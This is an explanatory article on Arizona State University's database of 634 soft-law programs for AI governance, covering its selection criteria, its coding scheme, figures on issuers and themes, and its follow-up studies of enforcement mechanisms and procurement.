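# Arizona State University's database of soft-law programs for artificial intelligence

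## What the database contains and how it was built

Arizona State University's database of soft-law programs for artificial intelligence is a free public catalogue of 634 initiatives in which governments, companies and non-profit organisations set out how people should build, use or manage AI. The programs date from 2001 to 2019. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant, of the university's Center for Law, Science and Innovation, led the work and released the database in 2021 with a full report, "A Global Perspective of Soft Law Programs for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence". They also wrote shorter accounts for a wider public, including *How soft law is used in AI governance*, their launch article for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In that article, they called the database the largest compilation of AI soft law to date and offered it as a reference library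 for anyone comparing programs or drafting a new one.

Each entry in the database is a program, meaning a single soft-law initiative, such as a set of principles, a national strategy, a technical standard or a code of conduct.

### Soft law, hard law and the pacing problem

In the database, soft law means a program that sets substantive expectations but that government cannot directly enforce. Marchant used nearly the same words two years earlier in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD AI Principles are an example. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation with 38 member countries, published them in 2019 as a baseline for managing AI. No government can use them to fine a company that ignores them.

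Hard law is legislation and regulation that government can enforce. Examples include the biometric laws of Illinois, Texas and California, which Gutierrez mentioned in a 2021 interview with the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York. Joshua Abbott, the center's executive director, also counted executive orders, court decisions and local ordinances as hard law in ASU News' *ASU experts produce special Jurimetrics issue on soft law* (2021).

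Marchant told the Carnegie Council that soft law includes both industry self-regulation, which people often take to be the only type, and government guidance not backed by penalties. Gutierrez gave the example of driverless cars. About 14 or 15 countries in the database have guidelines on how firms should develop, test and launch them, and what firms should report, but no national regulation that makes firms comply.

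The database's creators study soft law because technology changes faster than legislation, which is known as the pacing problem. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, cites a 2011 chapter by Marchant and describes the problem as industry labs innovating faster than politicians and officials can make rules. Gutierrez explains that a new technology needs money and ideas, whereas a statute needs legislators to agree, an executive to sign and the affected interests to be persuaded.

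Marchant came to soft law through nanotechnology. About 15 years before the interview, he attended an off-the-record meeting of US federal agencies, all of which expected to depend on soft law in the short term. They had no agreed definitions or measurement methods to base regulation on, and they thought it would take ten years to get them. In his 2019 paper, Marchant argued that AI has the same problem and others. It cuts across industries and agency jurisdictions, and some of its risks, such as technological unemployment, fall under no existing regulator. He expected soft law to fill most of the gap, at least in the interim.

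He did not think it would fill the gap well. The same paper calls soft law a second-best solution, with vague wording that the "good guys" follow and the "bad guys" do not. Hadfield and Clark accept the pacing problem but think that delay is only part of the difficulty. They think statutes and court rulings are poorly suited to controlling AI systems, however quickly they are made, and that leaving the detail to industry standards leaves choices about values to people whom voters cannot hold to account. They propose a market of private regulators, in which government licenses the regulators and sets the outcomes they must achieve. The pacing problem is therefore a good explanation of why so much soft law appeared before much legislation did, but a catalogue of published programs cannot show whether the soft law worked.

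### The project behind it

The database is the middle part of a project that Marchant began about two years before the interview. Gutierrez described the project in the interview as a study of soft law's past, present and future.

The historical part appeared as a special issue of the law journal *Jurimetrics*, with case studies of nanotechnology, the life sciences, environmental technologies, and information and communication technologies. Gutierrez, Marchant and Tournas (2020) drew the conclusions for AI in *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Historical Uses of Soft Law Governance*. Marchant described the case studies to the Carnegie Council as a "really mixed record". Gutierrez attributed the successes to incentives, saying that organisations followed a program when they gained from doing so or when hard law was the likely alternative. Because of this finding, the team searched every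 program for enforcement mechanisms, meaning any publicly disclosed arrangement for putting the program into practice or checking compliance.

The database is the part of the project about present soft law. Work on it was under way by January 2020, when the Center for Law, Science and Innovation presented its plan to compile AI soft law to 30 people from universities, companies and non-profits. The center reported on the event in *Workshop on the Governance of AI through Soft Law* (2020). In a later notice, it said it had spent a year and a half on the database. For the part of the project about the future, Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021) edited a special issue on how to make AI soft law more trustworthy and effective, with articles on topics including insurance, review boards and international standards.

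The Charles Koch Foundation funded the project. The university's records list a $460,000 grant, *Advancing Soft Law Governance for Artificial Intelligence*, that ran from September 2019 to June 2022. They also list a second Koch grant of $430,000, *Soft Law Governance of Artificial Intelligence Phase 2*, that ran from January 2023 to August 2024, too late to have paid for the original database.

The project started from a position somewhat favorable to soft law. ASU News presented it as an inquiry into an alternative to traditional regulation, which "can hinder innovation and quickly become outdated". Two contributors to the 2021 special issue worked at the Charles Koch Institute, though they wanted hard law for government use of facial recognition and soft law only for commercial use. This background probably matters more when judging the authors' recommendations than when using factual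 entries such as a document's publisher and date.

Abbott told ASU News that the grant let the center hire law students to help with the original research and to gather and analyse the data. *Procurement in AI Soft Law Governance Programs*, Gutierrez and Marchant's spreadsheet of passages from the database, lists seven key contributors on its cover sheet: Abbott, Matthew Ruth, Kaylee Hoffner, Alexander Kearl, Alec Carden, Timmy Lee and Morgan Stevens. The list does not identify which of them were students.

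### How the team selected programs

The team found the 634 programs through a scoping review, a search that maps what exists on a broad subject and usually does not grade the quality of each item, so a short list of ideals and a long technical guide each count as one entry. Marchant's 2019 paper describes both Google's seven AI principles and *Ethically Aligned Design*, a draft guide of more than 250 pages by the engineering society IEEE.

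A program had to meet three criteria to be included. The team lists them in *Soft law 2.0*, a summary for the OECD's AI website, and on the cover sheet of the procurement spreadsheet.

To be included, a program first had to fit the definition of soft law. The definition covers government guidance and industry standards as well as the better-known corporate principles, but excludes statutes and binding regulations. It does not require compliance, so a program qualifies even if its issuer never acted on it. In 2019 Marchant also counted as soft law what he and the ethicist Wendell Wallach call "process soft law", such as building ethical rules into an AI system or setting up oversight within a company's board. The search will have missed some of these measures, since they may leave no public document.

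The second criterion concerns subject matter, and its two versions differ by one word. In *Soft law 2.0*, a program must "address" the governance or management of AI methods or applications; on the cover sheet, it "emphasizes" them. Most entries would pass either test. A national digital strategy with one chapter on AI might pass only the "address" test, and a general data protection code that never mentions AI would presumably fail both. It is worth searching for such borderline documents by name before concluding that a country has none.

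Finally, the program had to be published by 31 December 2019. Gutierrez and Marchant call the result a snapshot. It excludes UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which the General Conference adopted in November 2021, and every program written in response to ChatGPT, released in November 2022. Gutierrez told the Carnegie Council in 2021 that he would not be surprised if 200 programs had appeared since the cut-off. His guess is equal to almost a third of the database, in about a year and a half.

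Language also limited what the database includes, though it was not one of the formal criteria. Gutierrez said in the same interview that the study had "plenty of limitations" and that the team focused mainly on programs in English, using Google Translate for the others it came across. Machine translation is much less useful for finding documents, such as a ministry's guidance published only in Korean or Portuguese, than for reading them. Nobody can tell from the database how many such documents the team missed. Translation may also have affected the coding, since a label for "transparency" or "explainability" can depend on which English word the software chose.

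Gutierrez and Marchant do not give their search terms in the Brookings article, in *Soft law 2.0*, or on the cover sheet. They also do not state there how many people coded each program or whether they measured agreement between coders. Claims that depend on the reliability of the coding should therefore cite the full report, to which the cover sheet refers readers for the method.

### What counts as soft law

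The first criterion carries most of the weight, and legal scholars do not agree on it. Rochel (2022), in *Learning from the Ethics of AI*, took 41 ethical guidelines on AI and asked which of them are soft law. His answer was that it depends on the definition. He did not defend one definition of his own. He broke the existing ones into three parameters:

- whether the norm is legally binding;
- who created it, for instance a state, an international organisation, a company or an NGO;
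- what effects it can have in law.

The third parameter, legal effect, divides the field most. Some soft law has legal effects in the strict sense. When a state publicly commits itself to a norm, other states may rely on that commitment under the principle of good faith, and the commitment can also serve as evidence of an emerging international custom. Other documents have only what Rochel calls legally relevant effects, such as guiding the interpretation of existing law or preparing the political discussion of a future law. Only states and intergovernmental organisations can produce strict legal effects, so a scholar who reserves the term "soft law" for documents with those effects must exclude everything written by companies and NGOs. A wider definition that also accepts legally relevant effects can include these documents.

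Gutierrez and Marchant count any program that sets expectations government cannot directly enforce, regardless of who wrote it. This broad definition suits a study of how organisations try to govern AI, but their total of 634 depends on it. An international lawyer who uses a strict definition of soft law would count far fewer programs in the same documents.

The disagreement matters little in practice, because the database records who issued each program. A user with a stricter definition can exclude the entries from companies and non-profits, decide how to treat the joint ones, and recount. The user must also check the level of government, because Rochel is writing about states and international bodies, whereas the database's government category includes provincial and local authorities, as Gutierrez explained to the Carnegie Council.

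### The coding scheme

The team coded each program with 14 variables that describe the program as a whole, such as its year, and with labels from a set of 93 that describe what its text is about. The labels are 15 broad themes and the 78 sub-themes into which the team divided them. Together, the variables and labels make up the 107 "variables and themes" in the Brookings article. Gutierrez and Marchant write "up to" 107 because a program receives only the labels that apply to its text.

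The team labelled individual excerpts by theme and sub-theme, and one program can contain many excerpts. Themes include education and the displacement of labour, and transparency and explainability; AI literacy is a sub-theme. According to Gutierrez, these labels are what make the database powerful, because someone drafting a policy on autonomous weapons can go straight to what earlier programs contain on the subject. The labels also allow counts by excerpt as well as by program, and a long document can add many excerpts while counting as only one program.

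*Soft law 2.0* reports on six characteristics of the programs: place of origin, year, issuer, type, intended influence and enforcement mechanisms. The codebook, a sheet in the procurement spreadsheet, describes every variable and theme.

*Type* has seven values: recommendation or strategy, principles, standards, professional guidelines or codes of conduct, partnerships, certification or voluntary programs, and voluntary moratoria or bans. The totals for the seven add up to 634, so each program has only one type. Some initiatives fit more than one. The Partnership on AI, which Marchant described in 2019, began as an alliance of large technology companies and later took in think tanks and charities. It is a partnership, but it has also published a set of tenets that resemble other organizations' AI principles. A coder has to choose one type or enter it as two programs. Anyone collecting AI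 principles would therefore need to search the other types as well.

The team sorted each program's *issuer* into government, the private sector and non-profits. A program can come from any one of these, any two, or all three, which gives seven combinations. The team calls the mixed cases alliances, a term that also covers single bodies organised jointly by more than one sector. *Soft law 2.0* gives standard-setting organisations and professional associations as examples of groups that all three sectors organise jointly. A standard from such a body may well be listed under the three-way alliance, even if a reader would look for it under non-profits.

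The database classifies programs by *intended influence*. In *Soft law 2.0*, 82% of the programs in the database aim to influence others as well as the organisation that adopted them, and 18% aim to influence only that organisation.

### Two programs in the scheme

The OECD AI Principles are the example that the team works through most fully in *Soft law 2.0*. Their coding looks like this:

| What the team recorded | Possible values | OECD AI Principles |
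|---|---|---|
| Place of origin | A country or region, or international | International |
| Year of publication | 2001 to 2019 | 2019 |
| Issuer | Government, private sector, non-profit, or a combination | Government (multilateral) |
| Intended influence | Own organisation only, or others as well | Others as well |
| Themes in the text | Up to 15 | 10 |
| Sub-themes in the text | Up to 78 | 18 |

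The debatable entry is the issuer, the OECD, which the team treats as a government body because its members are states. Yet when Gutierrez told the Carnegie Council about programs that government, companies and non-profits lead together, he named the OECD as one of the institutions behind them. He may have been thinking of how the OECD works with companies and non-profits to spread its principles. Either classification is defensible.

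Google's AI principles, which its chief executive Sundar Pichai announced in June 2018, belong to the 18%. The team coded them as internal, along with the guidelines of the telecommunications company Deutsche Telekom, because they shape how employees manage AI and let the public know what to expect of the company. The team judged that neither company published its text to influence outsiders.

That is a judgement about purpose, which is hard to infer from a document. Gutierrez lists avoiding hard law among the reasons organisations create soft law, and gives the example of the video game industry, which set up its own rating system to keep Congress from imposing one. A company that publishes AI principles with the same hope is addressing legislators as well as its staff, whatever the text contains. It is safer to read "internal" as meaning that the program places its expectations on the issuer's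 own people. A researcher who wants to know how companies tried to influence AI policy should keep these programs in the sample.

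## How to read the figures on who issues AI soft law and on what themes

More than half of the 634 programs are recommendations or strategies, and governments issue more programs than any other sector. Both findings depend on a search that stopped at the end of 2019 and was mainly in English.

### Types, dates and places

*Soft law 2.0* gives the number of programs of each type:

| Type | Programs | Share |
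|---|---|---|
| Recommendation or strategy | 344 | 54% |
| Principles | 158 | 25% |
| Standards | 60 | 9% |
| Professional guidelines or codes of conduct | 23 | 4% |
| Partnerships | 21 | 3% |
| Certification or voluntary programs | 16 | 3% |
| Voluntary moratoria or bans | 12 | 2% |

The largest category is broad enough to include both a national AI strategy and a charity's advice to a ministry. The paper on the database describes the 158 principles as one of the largest known collections of such documents.

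The figure of 60 standards is easy to misuse. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites a later dataset by Faveri and Marchant that has more than 1,400 AI standards from four standards bodies. Some of the difference is growth since 2019, and some probably comes from searching the standards bodies directly. Counts also don't measure influence. According to Hadfield and Clark, almost all government efforts to regulate AI have turned to technical standards bodies, so the 60 standards may have more influence in practice than the 344 recommendations and strategies.

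The team found only 20 programs from 2001 to 2014, fewer than two a year. According to the Brookings article, about 90% of the database dates from 2017 to 2019, or roughly 190 programs a year. An earlier review of 84 ethics guidelines (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) found a similar surge, with 88% released after 2016. The rise is surely real, though the search may exaggerate it a little because old web pages disappear and an early code for robots may not mention AI.

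The programs come from 64 countries and regions. The United States, international organisations and Europe together account for about 54% of them. Sub-Saharan Africa (only Kenya and Mauritius) and South Asia (only India) are the least represented. Jobin and her co-authors found no guidelines at all from individual African or South American countries. The United States accounted for 24% of the guidelines they found, close to the 26% that the Arizona figures imply. Both searches favoured English, so their agreement is weak evidence that the rest of the world wrote little.

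### Who issues the programs

Governments acting alone issued 36% of the programs, according to the Brookings article. Alliances of government, companies and non-profits issued 21%, and alliances of non-profits and companies issued 12%. That leaves 31% for companies alone, non-profits alone, and governments working with either companies or non-profits, but not both.

Governments alone issued 36% of the programs and had some part in at least 57%. The higher figure shows only in a weak sense that governments were behind most AI soft law, because it counts three-sector alliances. These include standards bodies and professional associations, where officials may be a small minority.

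The authors also break down the issuers for the three largest places of origin. They publish percentages only, but the number of programs can be worked out from them:

| Issuer | United States | International | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government alone | 39 (23.93%) | 26 (24.76%) | 36 (51.43%) |
| Private sector alone | 38 (23.31%) | 1 (0.95%) | 1 (1.43%) |
| Non-profits alone | 20 (12.27%) | 8 (7.62%) | 4 (5.71%) |
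| Non-profits and private sector | 35 (21.47%) | 11 (10.48%) | 8 (11.43%) |
| Government and non-profits | 15 (9.20%) | 2 (1.90%) | 9 (12.86%) |
| Government and private sector | 1 (0.61%) | 4 (3.81%) | 0 (0%) |
| All three sectors | 15 (9.20%) | 53 (50.48%) | 12 (17.14%) |
| **Total** | **163** | **105** | **70** |

The calculation assumes that the smallest percentage in each column represents one program. For the US, 0.61% implies a total between 163 and 165, and only 163 makes all the other US percentages match whole numbers of programs. The same method gives 105 international programs (from 0.95%) and 70 European ones (from 1.43%). These totals add up to 338, or 53% of the database, close to the reported 54%. Doubling a column's total would produce the same percentages but push the combined share well past 54%.

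### The contrast between the United States and Europe

*Soft law 2.0* contrasts the United States, where the three sectors have "comparable representation", with Europe, where governments and their alliances account for around 81% of programs and companies play a marginal role. Gutierrez's explanation, given in the Carnegie Council interview, is that Europe leans towards the precautionary principle, under which governments act against a possible harm before they have full proof of it, while the United States is more hands-off.

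Government took part in 57 of the 70 European programs (81%) and 70 of the 163 American ones (43%). The shares differ so much because organizations outside government issued far more programs in the United States. Companies acting alone issued 38 programs there and one in Europe, while alliances of companies and non-profits issued 35 in the United States and eight in Europe. Governments acting alone issued almost the same number in both places, 39 in the United States and 36 in Europe.

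Precaution is a poor explanation for the shortage of European company programs. A simpler one is that many of the companies best known for AI are American. A precautionary government might also be expected to pass hard law, which the database leaves out. Gutierrez could reply that governments use soft law to warn firms that hard law is coming, a point he has also made. Testing that idea would mean checking which European programs came before legislation on the same subject, which can't be done with the issuer percentages.

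Counting alliances also reduces the contrast. European companies took part in 21 of the 70 programs (30%), which is more than marginal but well below the American 55%. Non-profits took part in similar shares of European (47%) and American (52%) programs.

Gutierrez overstated the balance within the United States when he told the Carnegie Council that each sector had "about 20-something percent". That fits government (24%) and companies (23%), but non-profits acting alone issued only 12% of the US programs. He may have been thinking of the 21% that non-profits issued jointly with companies. The phrase "comparable representation" is easier to defend if alliances are counted, because government then took part in 43% of the US programs, companies in 55% and non-profits in 52%.

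### What "Europe" means

A more serious problem with the contrast is that "Europe" is ambiguous. It could mean the whole continent, including programs from countries such as France and Germany, or only bodies that work across Europe, such as the European Commission and the Council of Europe. In the second case, each country's own programs would be counted under that country's name.

"Europe" seems to mean the continent in the discussion of "Europe's governments" and the region's philosophy, but in the data it probably doesn't cover the whole continent. The Brookings article names the United Kingdom separately from Europe, and Gutierrez described the jurisdictions as running from Argentina to the Vatican. The Vatican would hardly need its own entry if "Europe" covered the continent.

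The single European company program is stronger evidence. The database includes the AI guidelines of Deutsche Telekom, a German company, which would account for that one program. But the list that Jobin and colleagues compiled by April 2019 also has AI guidelines from SAP in Germany, Telefónica in Spain, and Tieto and OP Group in Finland. A much larger search is unlikely to have missed all four. The team probably recorded company programs under their home countries and used "Europe" for Europe-wide bodies.

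If so, the comparison is between a country with many companies and a group made up largely of public institutions. In the list by Jobin and colleagues, companies wrote five of the 13 documents from EU member states but none of the six placed at EU level. Government would issue most of such a group's programs whatever Europeans thought about precaution. Government's share of the international programs is also 81%, which gives this explanation some support.

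The project's published summaries don't settle the question, but a user can by looking for France or Germany in the database's place-of-origin column. If these countries have their own entries, a fair comparison with the United States would add the programs of individual European countries to the 70 and count the issuers again. Until somebody has done that, it is better not to cite the 81% as a fact about the continent.

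### Two ways of counting themes

One measure of how common a subject is among the programs is the number of excerpts with its label. By this measure, education and displacement of labour is the leading theme, with 815 excerpts, followed by transparency and explainability, then ethics. The other measure is the share of programs that contain a label at least once. General transparency is the leading sub-theme by this measure, appearing in 43% of programs, or about 270. The Brookings article lists general mentions of discrimination and bias, and AI literacy, as the next most common sub-themes.

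Subjects can rank differently by number of excerpts than by number of programs. Suppose ten companies each publish a page of principles with one sentence on transparency, and one government publishes a strategy with 15 passages on schools and retraining. Education then ranks first by excerpts (15 to ten), although only one program mentions it and ten mention transparency.

Documents differ in length far more than in the number of subjects they cover. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) recorded both for 21 guidelines. Microsoft's list of principles had 75 words and covered six ethical topics, while the first full edition of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* had 108,092 words and covered 18. The Asilomar AI Principles, from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, and the Obama administration's report on the future of AI both covered 12 topics, but the report was 35 times as long.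 Those two documents count almost equally when programs are counted, but the report can count for many times as much when excerpts are counted.

The 815 excerpts average about 1.3 per program, but a few dozen long strategies could supply most of them, so the total doesn't show that most programs discuss the subject. It also isn't directly comparable with the 43%, because 815 is the number of passages on a broad theme, while 43% is the share of programs that discuss a narrow sub-theme.

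The leading theme also combines two subjects, education and job displacement. A plan to pay for more master's degrees in machine learning, probably prompted by worry about having too few skilled workers, would presumably add to the 815, and so would a warning that automation will put drivers out of work. The figure therefore cannot show that job loss was the main worry in AI soft law, or even a major one. Supporting that claim would require using the sub-theme labels to pick out the passages on displacement, reading a sample of them, and counting programs as well as excerpts.

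### Why earlier reviews found something different

Two reviews from 2019 appear to contradict the database. Of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues studied, companies issued 19 and government agencies 18. Hagendorff told Tech Monitor, a technology news site, that labour displacement was among several issues that were "very often severely neglected", whereas education and displacement lead the themes in the Arizona database.

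Much of the disagreement about issuers comes from the categories. Jobin and colleagues counted eight documents from intergovernmental and supranational organisations separately, while the Arizona team treats a body like the OECD as government. With those eight included, the public sector issued 26 documents in Jobin's set, or 31%, not far from the Arizona team's 36%. The two sets differ more on companies. In Jobin's set, companies and their alliances issued 23 documents, or 27%. The Brookings article ranks alliances of non-profits and companies third among issuers, at 12%, so companies acting alone apparently issued no more than that.

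Hagendorff's paper is milder on labour than his remark to Tech Monitor. He found that eight of the 21 guidelines he reviewed covered the future of employment, the same number that covered public awareness and education about AI, a separate category. The paper's section on missing topics does not include employment. Still, eight is well below the 17 that covered privacy, accountability or fairness. The short lists from Microsoft, DeepMind, Google and IBM all left employment out.

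National strategies could explain both differences. Governments write them, so including them lowers companies' share of the total. They are also long and include plans for schools, universities and the labour market, which a company has little reason to discuss in a list of principles. The database has 344 recommendations and strategies and only 158 sets of principles. Hagendorff excluded documents that dealt only with a national context, such as a report by the British House of Lords, though he made exceptions for the United States, China and the EU. Jobin and colleagues searched for phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI" and kept only documents that took an ethical position.

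The review did include some national plans, and these support the explanation. One was South Korea's master plan for an "intelligent information society", which the review cites on the labour market and the need for a social safety net. According to the review, public-sector issuers particularly emphasised AI's effect on the labour market.

The explanation is plausible, but it can't be checked from the published summaries, which don't break down issuers or themes by type of program. Anyone with the database could test it by recounting only the 158 sets of principles. If companies move up and education and labour move down, the type of document accounts for the difference. If they stay where they are, the difference has another cause, perhaps the choice of labels.

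The same caution applies to transparency. Jobin and colleagues found it in 73 of 84 documents, or 87%, twice the 43% in the Arizona database. Their category also included explainability, disclosure and several related ideas, while the 43% covers a single sub-theme across a collection with many strategies and technical standards. The gap therefore does not mean that interest in transparency halved.

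### Where the authors' accounts disagree

The database creators' written summaries are fairly consistent. Most of the discrepancies come from the Carnegie Council interview, where Gutierrez was speaking off the cuff. The best sources for the number of places are a notice from ASU Law and Gutierrez's essay for The Regulatory Review, *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (2022), which both give 64.

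| Figure | What the accounts give | Which to cite |
|---|---|---|
| Government's share | Brookings: 36%; *Soft law 2.0*: about one-third; Carnegie Council: "40-something percent" | 36%, specifying government alone |
| Programs from the early years | *Soft law 2.0*: 20 in 2001–2014; Carnegie Council: maybe 20 up to 2015 or 2016 | 20 in 2001–2014 |
| Programs from the later years | Brookings: about 90% in 2017–2019; Carnegie Council: about 90% in 2016–2019; *Soft law 2.0*: over 94% in 2015–2019 | About 90% in 2017–2019 |
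| Places of origin | ASU Law and The Regulatory Review: 64; *Soft law 2.0*: over 60; Carnegie Council: about 65 | 64 countries and regions |
| US non-profits alone | *Soft law 2.0*: 12.27%; Carnegie Council: "20-something percent" | 12% |

The "40-something percent" for government matches neither the 36% of programs it issued alone nor the figure of at least 57% for programs in which it had any part. It could cover the programs government issued alone or with one other sector, but Gutierrez did not say so. The 64 places of origin are not all countries, because "international" is one of the options.

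*Soft law 2.0* dates only 20 programs to before 2015, which would put the later ones at 97% of the database, but it gives their share as "over 94%". A few programs without a clear date would explain the difference. Tech Monitor takes the 90%, 21% and 12% figures from the team's own research, so it is not a second source for them. When a figure has to be exact, it is best to count the database entries directly and publish the filters with the result.

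## Using the programs' text to study enforcement and procurement

Gutierrez did two follow-up studies of the text of the 634 programs. In the first, he looked for any stated means of putting each program into practice. In the second, he and Marchant collected the programs' material on procurement, meaning how governments and companies buy AI systems.

### How many programs disclose an enforcement mechanism

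About 31% of the programs, or roughly 195, publicly disclose an enforcement mechanism. *Regulating Machine Learning* (Marchant, 2023) takes this figure from *Transitioning From Ideas to Action* (Gutierrez, 2021), the journal article on the enforcement study. Gutierrez also gave 31% in the Carnegie Council interview. The Brookings article rounds the figure to "about 30%", and Marchant also rounded in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), where he wrote that about two-thirds of the programs had no public mechanism. It is best to cite 31% and keep the word "publicly".

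The team could record only what issuers had published. Gutierrez pointed out in the interview that some programs may have enforcement mechanisms that their issuers never published. A company might discipline staff who break its AI principles, for example, without mentioning this on its website. An issuer can also announce an ethics committee that never meets. The share of programs that are enforced could therefore be higher or lower than 31%.

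The figure also combines very different kinds of documents. More than half of the programs are recommendations or strategies, and many of these advise other organizations. A think tank that urges a ministry to fund research has nothing of its own to enforce, while a certification program consists largely of checking compliance. To find out how often companies back their AI principles with enforcement measures, a researcher would need to filter the database for those principles and recalculate the share.

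Researchers can also code enforcement by who issued a document. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts a "should" as enforceable soft law if the issuing body has enforcement powers. That rule includes a financial regulator's guidance even if it names no enforcement mechanism, and excludes a company's principles even if they come with an ethics board. The Arizona team's rule would give the opposite result in both cases, so figures from the two studies are not comparable.

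### Levers and roles

Gutierrez and Marchant classify the mechanisms in two ways. One is by resources: an internal mechanism uses the organisation's own, while an external one brings in third parties. The other is by kind: levers are actions, such as training staff, and roles are people with responsibility for carrying out those actions. *Soft law 2.0* arranges the mechanisms like this:

| | Internal | External |
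|---|---|---|
| **Levers** | Employee training, procedures, commitments, indicators, a budget | Third-party verification, leverage over others |
| **Roles** | Champions, units, committees, commitment from top executives | Committees |

Suppose a company adopts a code against bias in hiring software. Training its recruiters to spot biased results would be an internal lever, and paying an outside firm to test the software would be an external one. A senior employee assigned to promote the code would be a champion, which is an internal role. A panel of outside experts who review the company's progress would be an external role.

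The accounts differ on whether committees are roles or levers. *Soft law 2.0* lists them as roles, but the Brookings article gives them as an example of levers, and Gutierrez called both committees and champions levers in the interview. The distinction is hard to maintain because a committee is a group of people, but setting one up is an action. A researcher who wants to count levers and roles separately should first check the codebook and state which category includes committees.

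Leverage also fits awkwardly among the external mechanisms. *Soft law 2.0* describes these as mechanisms in which independent third parties oversee a program, but in its example of leverage, a company uses its influence to supervise third parties, its supply chain partners.

The 31% figure includes programs with mechanisms as different as a training course and an independent audit, although only the audit gives outsiders a reason to believe the issuer. The share of programs that disclose an independent check is probably well below 31%, but neither the Brookings article nor *Soft law 2.0* reports it.

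### The charge of ethics washing

Critics of soft law say that much of it is ethics washing, meaning that organisations publish principles to look responsible and then don't act on them. Angela Daly, a technology law scholar at Strathclyde University, told Tech Monitor (2021) that industry sometimes uses ethics to look as if it is doing something, hoping to fend off regulation.

Marchant concedes most of this. He wrote in his 2019 paper that soft law sometimes serves as "whitewashing". When Wallach asked him in the Carnegie Council interview whether companies could misuse soft law to block effective regulation, he answered "absolutely" and said this had happened with earlier technologies and was happening with AI. He also thought that companies had earned the public's distrust, citing Theranos, Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal and Google's dismissal of some of its ethicists. In his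 2023 article, he wrote that the lack of enforcement measures in most AI programs "no doubt contributes to this unease".

The 69% of programs that disclose no enforcement mechanism can't be cited as evidence of ethics washing, because that charge is about motive, which the team did not code. The charge is also mainly about companies, and governments had some part in more than half of the programs. A city council that publishes advice without a mechanism may lack the staff to follow it up. Disclosing a mechanism doesn't rule out ethics washing either, since a company that wants to look responsible has good reason to announce an advisory board. Comparing the share for companies alone with the share for governments alone would at least show whether companies disclose mechanisms less often.

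### The Soft Law 2.0 proposal

Gutierrez and Marchant answer the charge with Soft Law 2.0, a proposal that every program should include incentives and enforcement mechanisms from the start. Incentives give an organisation reasons to comply, and mechanisms are the means by which it does so. They think incentives come first, because an organisation with no reason to comply won't build the mechanisms. Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021) go further and advise organisations not to spend resources on programs they don't intend to enforce.

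They consider several incentives. One is the threat of hard law, which led video game publishers to set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board. Others control access to something an organisation needs. In stem-cell research, leading journals publish only authors who follow the field's guidelines, and Marchant told the Carnegie Council that this has had a "huge impact" on scientists. Funders could attach similar conditions to grants, and insurers to liability cover. Reputation can also be an incentive, particularly if independent bodies certify, rank or monitor those who sign up.

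Marchant has also proposed ways for the law to enforce soft law indirectly. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, which could include publicly adopting a code of conduct and then ignoring it. A court could also treat a company's failure to follow a well-known voluntary standard as evidence of negligence. However, the risk of FTC action gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, and Marchant already complains that soft law is too vague.

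Most of the evidence for these incentives comes from outside AI, in the case studies of earlier technologies that Gutierrez and colleagues summarised. The database supplied the 31% figure and the list of mechanisms. Marchant had already made parts of this case in January 2019, more than two years before the team released its data, when he listed insurers, funders, journals and the Federal Trade Commission as indirect enforcers.

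Tournas and Bowman (2021) reported that insurance "had no representation" in the database, so *AI Insurance* bases its argument on an older case, nanotechnology. Munich Re, Swiss Re and Lloyd's of London published early reports on the risks of nanotechnology, and in 2010 Lexington Insurance launched a policy for manufacturers of nanomaterials. Marchant told the Carnegie Council that insurers had a huge impact on how companies handled the technology. According to *AI Insurance*, though, insurers mostly used their existing policies with some changes, and Lexington apparently no longer offers its special one. The article shows that insurers took an interest early, but it gives little evidence of what manufacturers did differently as a result.

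The other two examples may not carry over to AI either. Stem-cell scientists need to publish in journals, but an AI company can launch a product without doing so. The video game publishers acted because they thought Congress might. Marchant said in 2021 that he didn't expect comprehensive US regulation of AI any time soon, and companies that agreed with him had little to fear from Congress. He also accepts that AI poses a harder problem than some other technologies, because some guidelines would cost companies money, for example by asking them not to deploy ways of manipulating people. Incentives work best when following the guidelines is also profitable, which may not be the case for the most important ones.

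Another objection is that adding mechanisms to hundreds of programs would be expensive. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* argues that overlapping soft law already adds to companies' compliance burdens through audits and conformity assessments. Marchant acknowledged to the Carnegie Council that no company can follow 600 programs, and said that in nanotechnology a single company could face about eight different standards for risk management. In 2019 he had proposed a coordinating committee to find gaps and overlaps among AI programs and score the programs against their stated goals. Soft Law 2.0 probably needs a similar body, or at least far fewer programs.

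The database alone can't show whether programs with mechanisms work better than programs without them, because it doesn't record compliance. A researcher would have to compare programs of both kinds that are similar in type and issuer, using other sources to find out what the organisations did. The authors call for more experiments and research on which combinations of incentives and mechanisms work. They published a law-journal version of *Soft law 2.0* in 2023. Marchant has since returned to the legal incentives in an article, aimed at US states, on private standards as "liability shields". It appears on the Minnesota Journal of Law, Science and Technology's *Gary E. Marchant* page.

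### The procurement study

Procurement could be one of these incentives, since a government that buys a lot of software can require its suppliers to follow a program. In The Regulatory Review, Gutierrez describes searching the text of all 634 programs for the word "procurement" and finding it 84 times, in 44 programs. From these passages he and Marchant compiled the 86 relevant statements in their procurement spreadsheet. He doesn't explain why there are more statements than uses of the word, but one passage can contain two pieces of advice.

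They then coded each statement for its direction (whom it was meant to guide) and its purpose. The essay gives percentages, from which the number of statements can be worked out:

| | Share | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| **Direction** | | |
| Internal | 72% | 62 |
| External | 22% | 19 |
| Both | 6% | 5 |
| **Purpose** | | |
| Improving processes | 66% | 57 |
| Creating soft law | 30% | 26 |
| Protecting rights | 27% | 23 |
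| Speeding up technology | 17% | 15 |

An internal statement guides people within the issuer's sphere of influence, as when a government advises its own agencies. External statements include a non-profit's advice to a government and a government's guidance to companies. The essay in one place describes the 22% as a share of programs, but the percentages for the three directions add up to 100%, so they must be shares of the 86 statements.

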